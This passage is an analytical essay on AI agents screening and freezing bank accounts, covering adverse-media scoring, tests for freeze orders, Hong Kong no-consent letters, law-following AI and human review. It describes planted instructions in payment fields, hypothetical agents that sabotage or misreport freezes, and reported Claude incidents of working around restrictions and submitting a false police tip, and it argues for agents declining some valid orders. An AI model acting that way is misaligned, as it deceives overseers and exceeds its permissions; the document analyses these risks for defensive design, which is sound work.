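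The question about negativity is the most likely to cause trouble. In an invented example, a campaigner for an unpopular but lawful cause has ten hostile profiles, each of which the model rates 0.7 for negativity and 0.1 for risk. A convicted fraudster has one court report, rated 1 on both, and nine pages about his football club, rated 0 on both. Both customers average 0.1 for risk, but the campaigner averages 0.7 for negativity and the fraudster 0.1. The model that gives the final score also receives the page-by-page answers, so it may take the conviction into account and discount the insults, but whether it does so reliably is untested.

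A bank that relies on an AI agent's risk scores could close accounts over political opinion without anyone there intending to. The record would show a high risk score, which looks objective. The closure could still break the UK's Payment Accounts Regulations, which forbid banks from denying people access to personal accounts because of lawful political views. The FCA also expects firms that screen applications automatically to watch for worse outcomes among particular groups.

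A better design would ignore each page's tone and have the agent record what the page alleges, whether the alleged act would be a crime, whether a court or regulator has confirmed the allegation, when the act happened, and which details connect it to this customer. A bank should also test the agent on campaigners, journalists and people whom a court has acquitted before using it on customers. These are recommendations, and no existing rule sets out such a test.

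### Three hard cases

A simple safeguard would be a rule against closing an account because of adverse media alone. This would be stricter than British or American law, which lets banks close many accounts for commercial reasons.

If a court fines a climate activist for blocking a road, her bank can confirm the press reports from the court record. A literal reading of the rule against relying on the press alone would then allow the bank to close her account. That seems wrong, because the offence has nothing to do with the account. The confirmed fact must itself be a reason to end the relationship, such as using the account for fraud. The bank may object that other customers are threatening to leave because of her, and experts in Compliance Week call reputation risk very real. That argument is fair for a private bank that sells prestige, but weaker for a high-street bank, since losing a current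 account can stop someone from receiving wages.

Suppose next that a newspaper reports that a travel agent sells fake visas, but nobody has charged him. His account shows many small payments from individuals, as any travel agent's would. Under the rule, the bank keeps the account open and asks for booking records, but if the allegation is true, more people may lose money while it waits. The bank can reduce this risk by briefly holding payments that fit the allegation and asking for the records within days. The account stays open if he produces them, but if he refuses, the bank may be unable to complete its checks, which is a ground for closure that does not depend on the newspaper's allegation.

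A bank that wants to get rid of a customer could demand documents that nobody could supply, then close the account because the checks had failed. To guard against this abuse, each request should concern a specific allegation and be one that an honest customer could answer.

In the last case, journalists report that a woman holds property for her brother-in-law, who is under UK sanctions. She is not on any sanctions list herself. The bank should not close her account. Closing it would normally mean paying out the balance, and if the journalists are right, some of that money belongs to a designated person, so the payment could breach the freeze. If they are wrong, she would lose her account because of a family connection. The bank should hold the funds it has reason to doubt and find out who owns or controls them, because that determines whether it must freeze them or restore her access.

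## When an agent should carry out, question or refuse a freeze

Banks often freeze an account on the instruction of a sanctions authority, a court, a police officer or one of their own managers. An agent has to decide which of these instructions to follow, because obeying all of them would let anyone who could write a convincing email get an account frozen, and obeying none would put its bank in breach the next time a sanctions list changed.

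### Four tests of a valid instruction

An agent can sort most instructions with four tests. No rule sets them out in this form, though US banks must already cite a specific legal authority when they report a rejected payment.

- Power: the instruction names a law, order or court decision that allows a freeze of this kind. "At the request of the authorities" does not name one.
- Sender: the bank has confirmed, through a channel it already trusts, that the instruction came from the body that holds the power. Calling the number printed on the letter confirms nothing.
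- Target: the details show that this customer is the person meant. If the order describes people by their conduct, they must also show that the customer did what it describes.
- Scope: the freeze goes no further than the power allows, in the accounts it covers, the amount and the time. An order to hold 36,000 rupees does not justify freezing the rest of a builder's money.

If an instruction passes all four tests, the agent should carry it out. If a test is unresolved and somebody could supply the missing fact, the agent should question the instruction. It should hold the money in the meantime only if it has a legal ground to do so. If no new fact could make the instruction pass, the agent should refuse.

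| Instruction | Power | Sender | Target | Scope | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions list update, every identifier matches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Freeze |
| Text inside a payment message | No | No | Irrelevant | No | Ignore it as a command; show it to a person |
| Hong Kong "no consent" letter | None to order a freeze | Yes, once confirmed | Usually | No | Treat it as evidence for the bank's own decision |
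| Order that describes people by conduct | Yes | Yes | Not without more facts | Yes | Question |
| Order that a court later annuls | Yes, as far as the bank can tell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Freeze; release when the ruling takes effect |
| Manager's request to freeze critics | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

### List updates and planted instructions

Suppose an agent downloads the latest sanctions list from OFAC's own website, and a new entry's full name, birth date and passport number all match a customer's record. The agent should freeze the account immediately, because the customer could empty it before a person had time to review the match. Someone can check the match afterwards, and the bank can release the funds if the customer is not the person listed.

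The agent still has to check the scope of the freeze, since a licence may already allow some payments. It also needs protection against faulty data. A bank with a million customers might have 20 on a sanctions list. If one update matches 500 customers on every detail, somebody has probably loaded the wrong file, even though each match passes the tests on its own. The bank should set a limit on freezes per update, above which the agent stops and asks.

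A payment's reference field might contain an order, in OFAC's name, to freeze the recipient's account. The payer writes that field, so the agent should treat the text as data about the payment, not as an instruction. Criminals are probably more tempted to try the opposite, writing that the bank has already verified the customer and can close the alert.

Language models are vulnerable to planted instructions because instructions and data both reach them as text. A bank can reduce the risk by splitting the work, so that the model that reads outside text only fills in fixed fields, such as a name, a date and an amount, and has no power to freeze or clear anything. The planted text should go to a person, because somebody may be attempting fraud.

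Real court orders also arrive as documents, so the agent extracts the court's name, the case number and the account, and the bank confirms these details with the court. The agent's permission to act comes from the bank's standing rule that it executes confirmed orders, so a sentence in the document cannot widen that permission.

### The Hong Kong letters

In Hong Kong, a bank commits an offence if it deals with property that it knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, is the proceeds of a serious crime. It must report any suspicion to the authorities. If the police then consent to a transaction, the bank is safe from prosecution for it. The police use a "letter of no consent" to inform the bank that it will not get that protection. The letter is not an order, though it can look like one.

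In November 2020 the securities regulator told the police that it suspected four members of one family of manipulating share prices. The police emailed three banks, urged them to file suspicious transaction reports and told them that letters of no consent would follow. The banks had no suspicions before the police contacted them, according to Allen & Overy's *Hong Kong 'No Consent' letters not guaranteed to freeze bank accounts*. They filed the reports, received the letters and froze the accounts. About ten months later a court made a restraint order, which replaced the letters.

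The family challenged the police, and on 30 December 2021 the Court of First Instance ruled in the family's favour. It found that the banks would have had no reason to file reports if the police had not contacted them, and that the police had in effect run a freezing system that no statute authorised. As Allen & Overy pointed out, the ruling did not stop banks from acting on police information. If the police explained their grounds and the bank found support for them in its own records, the bank could form its own suspicion.

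The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2023. It held that the accounts were frozen because the banks had chosen not to follow their customers' instructions, no doubt for fear of prosecution. The Hong Kong Department of Justice's summary, *Tam Sze Leung & Others v Commissioner of Police*, states that "Police have no power to require the bank to do anything." The judges added that customers could use private law against an infringement of their contractual or property rights, which in practice means suing the bank.

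In April 2024 the Court of Final Appeal unanimously ruled that the police had acted lawfully. According to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Tam Sze Leung and Others v Commissioner of Police*, the court found that each freeze was the bank's own act, so the police had not interfered with anybody's property rights and did not owe the family a hearing. The court also rejected the idea that banks would treat a police suspicion as an instruction they must always obey. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Legitimacy of the Letter of No Consent regime confirmed* likewise stresses that the police never held or seized the suspects' property.

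This reasoning depends on someone at the bank deciding whether to freeze the account. In the sequence the court described, the bank reviews its records after hearing from the police and disables the account only if the records do not dispel the suspicion. If an agent froze the account whenever such a letter arrived, it would skip that review, and the freeze would not have been decided by the bank or by the police, who have no power to make that decision.

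The agent can't ignore the police letter, because paying out money after such a warning may be a crime. It should treat the letter as serious evidence, collect the records relevant to the suspicion, ask the police for their grounds if they haven't given any, and refer the case to a person who can decide for the bank. A hold is reasonable while that person reads the file.

The agent can also track deadlines, each of which gives the bank a reason to review the freeze. Hong Kong police procedure gives investigators two working days after a bank's report to decide whether to consent. If they refuse, they review their no-consent letter every month, and it lapses after six months unless exceptional circumstances justify an extension.

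The judges' view that banks decide independently is somewhat optimistic. A bank that pays out despite a letter of no consent risks prosecution and gains little beyond one customer's goodwill. The law leaves the decision to the bank, but these incentives strongly favour freezing, and an agent trained on past decisions would learn to freeze every time.

### Orders that describe conduct, and orders that courts annul

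As far as any bank could tell, Canada's 2022 freeze order passed the tests of power and sender. It failed the test of target because it described people by their part in a protest, and banks could not observe who had taken part.

An agent could have tried to identify the protesters anyway. Suppose that 10,000 of a bank's customers used their cards in central Ottawa during the protest, and that 200 of them took part. A search of payments and social media that identified 90 percent of the participants, and wrongly picked out 5 percent of everyone else, would flag 180 protesters and 490 bystanders. These numbers are invented, but a search for a few people in a large crowd will usually flag more bystanders than participants.

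An agent facing such an order should check the names the authorities supply against the bank's customers, and ask what each person did, where and when. It should not infer participation from a petrol purchase or a post. The drawback is that a bank with a cautious agent would still have had a continuing duty under the order to look for designated persons, so its staff would have had to decide what search was reasonable and press the government for a method.

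Courts later found the same order unlawful, but an agent that refused it in February 2022 based on its own reading of the Emergencies Act would have agreed with their current view only by luck.

An agent can respond well once a court rules on a freeze. A ruling does not always end a freeze immediately, as Kadi's case shows, and an agent that had treated every Hong Kong letter as void after December 2021 would have been wrong under the later judgments. Before the bank releases any money, someone has to establish whether the ruling is in effect, whether it covers this account, and whether a different order also applies. If the money can be released, the bank should release it at least as quickly as it froze it.

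### A manager's list of critics

Suppose the head of public affairs asks the agent to freeze the accounts of forty customers who have been attacking the bank online. The sender is genuine and properly logged in, and the names and account numbers are correct. But no law allows a freeze for criticism, and in the UK it is illegal to close a personal account over lawful political opinions. The agent should refuse, even if the request comes by telephone from a minister's office.

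If the manager then says that the forty customers are suspected of fraud, the agent should ask what each of them did. A real suspicion is based on something specific, such as a payment, a date or a complaint from a victim.

A cleverer manager would ask only for a careful review of the forty accounts, with holds on any that show unexplained activity. Each review would be proper on its own, but the way the manager chose the customers would be wrong. If one ordinary customer in ten has a transaction that the bank cannot explain from its own records, a review of any forty will find about four. Those four would lose access to their money, and the bank would not have reviewed them if they had kept quiet. The agent should decline to use the list and offer to apply the usual monitoring rules to all customers.

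### Leaving legality to the courts

An order can pass all four tests and still be unlawful or unjust. One view is that the agent should carry it out regardless. The argument has three premises:

1. Only a court has the evidence and the authority to decide whether a government has exceeded its powers.
2. If each bank judged orders for itself, suspects would move their money to whichever bank judged most leniently.
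3. Courts can put a wrongful freeze right afterwards.

The premise about courts' authority is mostly sound, as the Canadian dispute shows. However, courts rule only on cases that somebody brings, and a customer who never learns the ground for a freeze will find it hard to bring one. The premise about lenient banks is strong when a freeze is meant to keep money from a designated person or preserve stolen funds, but it matters less when the freeze is meant to pressure the customer.

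The last premise is the weakest. A court can't undo an eviction by releasing the money later. Canada's freezes had ended almost two years before the first judgment. A government that wants only a short freeze can therefore achieve its full aim before a judge considers the case.

This view also has no good answer to some orders that are valid in form. A properly passed decree could, for example, freeze the accounts of every member of a religious minority and list them by identity number. It would cite a legal power, come from the right sender and identify its targets exactly, so an agent that checked only the form would freeze the accounts within the hour.

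### Following the law against the operator

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when the organisation running them wants them to, at least for high-stakes work. Such an agent is loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but only within the law.

They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its principal when it expects to get away with it. A competent henchman avoids crimes that are easy to trace, because those would get the principal into trouble. It treats the law as a list of prices. The argument for designing something better runs as follows:

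1. Principals will sometimes tell an agent to break the law, or set it goals that are easier to reach by breaking it.
2. Human staff hold back partly because a court could punish them personally. An agent has no such fear.
3. Making the principal liable does not always fill the gap.
4. Language models can now read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so developers no longer have to translate each rule into code.

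O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the gap in liability with a prison in a US state that cannot be sued. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will usually pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

A bank's customer is better off than that prisoner, because the bank remains liable for what its agent does. But governments sometimes remove that liability, as Canada did for institutions that complied with its order. Banks are also penalized mostly for failing to freeze, so a henchman would freeze innocent customers whenever it was in doubt. This is a good reason to want an agent that takes the limits on a freeze as seriously as the duty to freeze.

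The most practical objection is that the law is often unclear. Judges found the Hong Kong letters unlawful in 2021 and lawful in 2023. They disagreed about the law, and no change to the statute explains the difference. An agent told to follow the law in such a case can only guess how an appeal will end. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want agents to obey literally every law perfectly, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risk. They care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law. Unlike a disputed emergency power, the manager's list of critics would be a clear case in many countries.

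Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both the proposal's legal basis and its technical feasibility, and it is harder to be confident about the feasibility. An agent that follows the law during evaluation may not do so in every situation it encounters at a bank. Banks should therefore not rely on the model alone to apply the four tests. The software that places freezes can block a freeze unless the agent enters a legal authority from a register that bank staff maintain.

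O'Keefe and colleagues think their case is strongest where agents exercise government power, and they are unsure how far it extends to other fields. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still call the technology only "plausibly desirable". A bank is a private company, but it applies the state's power to a customer when it enforces a government's freeze, so the reasoning carries over fairly well. It does not help with the decree against a religious minority, though, because an agent that simply follows the law will enforce the decree if it is valid law.

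### The argument from many people's cooperation

The remaining view would let an agent decline an order even when the order is formally valid. Its basis is a claim about how abuses of power have worked in the past:

1. A ruler who wants to abuse power needs soldiers, police, officials and others to carry out the orders.
2. Some of them may refuse, and a ruler who expects refusals has to be more careful.
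3. If agents that always obey replace these people, the ruler no longer needs their cooperation.

So agents should be able to refuse as well. Forethought, a research organisation, developed this worry in its 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives it as a reason for a model to decline. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that would-be dictators' reliance on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce is a significant safeguard against tyranny, and that resistance by ordinary workers can also make a coup less profitable.

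Banks are an awkward example for this argument, because in 2022 Canadian bank staff complied with an order that courts later found unlawful. One reply is that the staff had little reason to refuse, since the order was public, a minister could be questioned about it in Parliament, and the police had supplied a short list of names. The argument is about flagrant abuses, which do not include a disputed emergency measure that divided judges.

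That reply is fair, but it only partly supports the premise about refusals. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the people in it, while a bank employee sees a name and a reference number, performs one small step, and may never learn what happened to the customer. Bank employees are therefore probably less likely than soldiers to refuse, so replacing them with software removes less of the safeguard. It still removes some of it, particularly the chance that one of several hundred employees tells a lawyer or a journalist what is going on.

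Agents that run the same model are also less likely than people to split over whether to refuse an order. If a thousand employees receive an unjust order and fifty refuse, the freeze takes longer, more money escapes it, and the public may hear about it. If a thousand banks run the same model, it will tend to refuse at all of them or at none.

### Does refusal give the vendor a veto?

The most serious objection is that the company that trains the model, which nobody elected, would gain a veto over the law. It might refuse for commercial reasons or because it misjudged a foreign dispute, and every bank that used its model would then fail to enforce a measure that a parliament had passed. O'Keefe and colleagues find law a more attractive basis for designing agents in a democracy partly because legislatures, unlike developers, have democratic legitimacy.

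An agent's refusal is a veto only if nobody else can place the freeze. Banks froze accounts long before they had AI agents, and a bank can keep the ordinary controls and train enough people to use them. If the agent declines, an employee can then read the order and place the freeze. The law can still be carried out, and the decision returns to the people whose cooperation the argument was meant to protect.

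The more accounts the government wants to freeze, the more this slows it down. Suppose each freeze takes an employee ten minutes. The roughly 257 accounts in Canada would have taken about 43 hours, or a day's work for six people spread across several banks. Freezing 300,000 accounts would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person. Small, targeted measures would hardly be delayed, but a mass freeze would need many employees to cooperate, and their cooperation matters most as a check in that case.

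A bank could get the same benefit more simply by never letting an agent freeze anything. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a similar ban for governments because it would also give up the advantages of using agents. A bank would mainly lose speed on ordinary sanctions updates, where minutes can matter and the agent hardly needs to use judgement.

The permission to decline should be narrow, because designated persons will also claim persecution, some of them persuasively. The agent should consider only the wording of the order, not the customer's plea. A reasonable trigger for declining would be an order that freezes people's accounts because of their religion, ethnicity or lawful opinions, without requiring any link to a crime, a threat or a designated person. Nationality would be a poor trigger, since ordinary sanctions sometimes restrict a country's nationals. The vendor should publish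 the trigger, and the bank should test it before relying on the agent.

Under this approach, an agent would carry out nearly every order that passes the four tests, including some that courts later annul. It would refuse requests from its own bank that plainly have no legal basis. It would decline a formally valid order only in the rare case that meets the published trigger. This approach is a judgement based on the arguments, and no regulator has adopted it.

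### Refusing openly

An agent that refuses a freeze should do so openly. It should tell the person who gave the instruction that it has not carried it out, say which test failed, and leave the account as it was. The person can then supply a missing fact, correct the agent or place the freeze by hand.

Sabotage takes those options away. An agent that objected to the manager's list might report placing forty freezes when it had placed none, or enter account numbers with one digit wrong. It might warn the customers, which could also be tipping off if an investigation exists. The bank cannot tell these acts from ordinary faults, though they may look admirable when the manager is acting wrongly. An agent that would deceive a bad manager would also deceive a good one it had misjudged, and might then quietly fail to place a legitimate freeze.

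On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes case studies of agents that pursued their own aims against a user's instructions. Their covert conduct included altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In a bank, an altered record could hide a freeze from the customer's lawyer, or hide from the regulator that a required freeze was never applied.

### Acting without being asked

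An agent might also go beyond its instructions by freezing an account because it has decided the customer is a criminal, or by sending the police a report that nobody at the bank has seen. If a human employee did this, the bank would talk to them to find out whether they had done good or harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is the best recent evidence against giving agents this freedom. It describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round tokens and fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

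A police tip form is the closest parallel to a bank's report. On 18 July 2026 a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

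Claude's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, when Anthropic told them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

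The model filled in the form because it had a task to perform on a page that contained one, not because it had concluded that someone was guilty and wanted to blow the whistle. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it believed it had found a launderer. It is better evidence that an agent can invent a report to the authorities and that its developer may take months to notice.

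It also doesn't show how often this happens. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations, and it found that new monitoring tools blocked every case in the report, so the risk may already be lower than in July.

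Such an error would still be worse at a bank than on a tip website. An invented suspicious activity report would name a real customer and carry the bank's authority, and a spam filter would be unlikely to catch it. Secrecy rules would keep the customer from learning of it and objecting. If an agent invented a report for one in every 100,000 of the 16 million alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, it would produce 160 invented reports.

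Fortune reports that most of the behaviour Anthropic described was what the company calls "persistence", in which the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a particular danger with freezes. An agent that lacks permission to freeze an account might place a fraud hold instead and renew it every few days. If the software requires a legal authority and the agent has none, the agent might enter one from an older case. The software should therefore check both that the authority exists and that it covers this customer and this action.

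The Philadelphia instructions failed because they listed what the model must not do, and the list was incomplete. A bank should list what the agent may do and block the rest. An agent can draft a suspicious activity report, for instance, but the tool that files it should be available only after a named employee has approved that report.

This rule is hardest to apply when a theft is in progress. An agent might see a pensioner's savings leaving in a series of transfers to a new account at three in the morning, when nobody is on duty to approve a hold. If the agent does nothing, the money will be gone before staff arrive. But a bank can foresee this situation and authorise the agent in advance to place short fraud holds, with limits on the amount and duration. The agent can then act under rules the bank has tested, without having to decide for itself whether the emergency justifies an exception.

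## Escalation and human decisions

When a case fits none of the bank's rules, the agent has to pass it to a person. This protects the customer only if that person actually makes the decision. An employee who approves 500 freezes an hour spends about seven seconds on each, which is too short to find a mistake.

### What makes a decision human

As a working definition, a decision is human if the reviewer has four things:

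- Evidence: the customer's record, the full list entry or order, and the facts behind the agent's recommendation.
- Time: long enough to read them.
- Authority: the power to reject the recommendation without a manager's permission or a penalty for slowing the queue.
- A record of differing: past cases, real or planted, in which the reviewer rejected what an agent recommended.

Banks need a record of how often reviewers disagree with the agent, because a reviewer who approves everything can look diligent. Suppose 2 percent of the agent's recommendations are wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of those. That reviewer should disagree in about 1 percent of cases, so the chance of no disagreement in 500 cases is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. If a reviewer approves 500 in a row, the agent is probably more accurate than the bank thinks or the reviewer isn't checking carefully. The bank can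 test this by planting some wrong recommendations and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

Canadian bank employees froze accounts in February 2022 because the police had supplied the names. The employees had almost no evidence, and it was doubtful whether they had the authority to refuse. By this definition, these were hardly human decisions, although no AI was involved.

### What European law reserves for people

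The European Union regulation that requires "meaningful human intervention" from 10 July 2027 does so in Article 76(5). A bank may adopt decisions that come from automated processes or AI systems on three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank obtained through its customer due diligence. The customer may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. And a person must intervene meaningfully in any decision to:

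- start, refuse or maintain a business relationship
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning a one-off transaction for someone who is not an established customer
- increase or reduce the due diligence on a customer.

Article 76(5) does not define "meaningful". It gives only the purpose, which is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) reads this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

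The case before the CJEU concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the agency would not tell her how it had weighed the data behind her score. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the customer, and the lender generally could not explain it.

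Many banks buy match scores from vendors. If a bank froze nearly every account that a vendor's system scored above 95, the SCHUFA reasoning would suggest that the vendor's score was the decision. The judgment concerned a score that one company produced and another used, so it does not settle how the rule applies to a bank that runs its own agent. Still, the court considered how often the human outcome followed the machine's, which is close to asking for a record of cases where the two differed.

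Article 22 of the GDPR may change, because the EU is negotiating amendments to the regulation in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, was still a compromise text for discussion.

### The UK allows more, and the US says little

Since 5 February 2026 the UK has had its own version of these rules. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. A bank may make significant automated decisions if it tells customers about them and lets them respond, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result.

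The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has published draft guidance on when a person's involvement in a decision is meaningful enough that these rules don't apply. Under *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person must be able to change the outcome, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data in every case. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. These criteria are similar to the four conditions above, but they add training and leave out time and past disagreement.

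Under the draft, ad hoc spot-checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The person must also act before the decision takes effect, so a bank that freezes an account at midnight and reviews the freeze at 9 a.m. has made an automated decision, however good the review is. UK law may still allow this, but the customer is entitled to the safeguards.

The ICO gives an automated freeze for suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. It also says that a system does not itself make a decision when it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A rule to freeze any account whose holder's name, birth date and passport number all match a new sanctions list entry looks more like the card example. But a language model that assesses whether two spellings refer to the same person is evaluating personal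 information, and so making a decision.

UK law lets an organisation use personal data for certain "recognised legitimate interests", including crime prevention, without weighing its interest against the individual's. The ICO notes that organisations cannot rely on this legal basis for significant automated decisions, so a bank that lets an agent freeze accounts without human involvement needs a different one.

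The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to agents. An FCA review of AI in retail finance proposed no special rulebook, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed, rather than agents that only provide information. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers. This is a good reason to end every chain of escalation with a named manager.

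US banks have less guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in April, excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. It also excludes fixed rules, so it would cover neither the date rule nor the language models in Huyut's experiment, though it would probably cover a statistical matcher. Banks face no supervisory criticism for departing from the new guidance, which also withdraws a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

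### Do clearing and freezing count?

| Rule | Clearing an alert | Freezing an account |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, Article 76(5) | Needs a person if it settles whether to accept or keep a customer; otherwise probably not | Not among the decisions that need a person |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not covered, because the customer loses nothing | Covered if no person really decides; lawful only under an exception |
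| UK GDPR | Probably not covered, for the same reason | Covered if a system evaluates the customer and no person really decides; allowed with safeguards |
| US model guidance | Not covered | Not covered |

This table is an interpretation, and no court has ruled on these uses of an agent. The entry on clearing alerts under Article 76(5) is the least certain. If an alert is the last obstacle to opening an account, clearing it amounts to accepting the customer, so a person should take part. When the bank rescreens existing customers overnight, clearing a false alert changes nothing for the customer, so it is hard to call that a decision to maintain the relationship.

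The entry for freezes in the same row is odd because an agent would need a person's help to refuse someone an account but not to freeze one, which can do more harm. The wording does not cover freezes because a freeze leaves the business relationship in place, and a payment from an existing account is not an occasional transaction. The GDPR fills much of this gap. A bank that froze accounts automatically would probably rely on the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law, since EU sanctions law requires the freeze. But the exception also requires that law to contain suitable safeguards, and a duty to freeze does not obviously authorise a machine to decide who the customer is.

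The need for human involvement is clearer for suspicious activity reports. Article 69 of the European Union regulation requires a bank's compliance officer to transmit them. A bank executive interviewed by KPMG says that in US practice, a computer "cannot be the last actor" in the decision to file a report.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

All these rules depend on the person reviewing a case to notice when the machine is wrong. Experiments in other fields give reason to doubt that the person will.

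In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent, because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. True matches are about as rare among sanctions alerts, so human reviewers may miss them too, although comparing two written records is a different task and a checklist may help.

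*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experts resist bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent. The comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

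An explanation may not help the reviewer much. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested three popular methods of explaining a model's output to people reviewing possible card fraud in online shopping, a task similar to reviewing a bank's alerts. They found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. The explanations were statistical, such as which features raised a score. A written reason from a language model might do better, but it might also persuade people more when it is wrong.

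Neither Huyut nor He and colleagues tested reviewers in this way, so the size of the problem in sanctions work is unknown. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that many employers that claimed to have human review in recruitment carried it out superficially or unevenly.

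The experiments suggest two changes to how banks present cases. ARIA, He and colleagues' agent at TikTok Pay, sends experts its self-questioning along with each question. This saves them time but also shows them its assessment before they have formed their own. For a random tenth of cases, a bank could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. It could also plant artificial true matches in the queue, as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into luggage X-rays. Planted cases make true matches less rare and let the bank measure each reviewer's miss rate.

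### A queue of 5,000 alerts

Suppose a bank has 5,000 alerts a day and a proper review takes ten minutes.

5,000 × 10 minutes = 50,000 minutes ≈ 833 hours

833 hours ÷ 8 hours ≈ 104 people

That is 104 people, assuming no breaks, holidays or sick leave. Each would handle 48 alerts a day. If 0.4 percent of the alerts were true matches, as in the earlier example of a bank with a million customers, each reviewer would see one about once a week.

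If a bank employed ten people instead, each would have to review 500 alerts a day, which leaves just under a minute per alert. The bank could still say that a person had approved every decision, but the reviewers would not have enough time to judge each alert.

In any queue, a bank gets more human judgement by letting ordinary code settle the clear cases than by requiring a person to click on every case. The date rule in Huyut's experiment cleared 82 percent of the innocent customers whom the search had flagged. If it cleared the same share of a bank's own alerts, about 900 would remain each day, which is 150 hours of work for a team of 19. With 40 people, the bank could spend more than 20 minutes on each alert. The saving would depend on how many list entries have a full birth date.

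### Should a person approve every freeze?

Freezes are far rarer than alerts, so having a person approve each one would be manageable. If a new sanctions list matched two of a bank's customers, approval would take someone 20 minutes. That person might notice that the bank had loaded the wrong file, or that a licence covers the account. A wrongful freeze can cause someone to lose their home, so it seems reasonable for a person to be accountable for the decision.

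The objection to waiting for human review is that it delays freezes. Under FATF's standard, freezes should happen "without delay", and sanctions lists change at night and at weekends. EU rules require an instant transfer to arrive within ten seconds, so a customer who hears about a new listing can empty an account before a reviewer acts.

Letting an agent place a hold while a person decides avoids most of this conflict, because delaying the formal freeze by an hour then does little harm. Banks should handle partial matches this way.

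If the name, birth date and passport number all match, the agent should freeze the account at once, and a person should confirm the freeze within hours. Waiting for approval adds little, because the bank's managers have already decided that such a match is enough to justify a freeze. Under the ICO's draft, this later check would not turn an automated decision into a human one, so the bank should still give the customer the safeguards for automated decisions.

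### Who decides what

The following scheme is inferred from the evidence in this and earlier sections and is not an existing standard. Any time limits not set by law are judgements, and a bank should adjust them to its own customers and risks.

| Action | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
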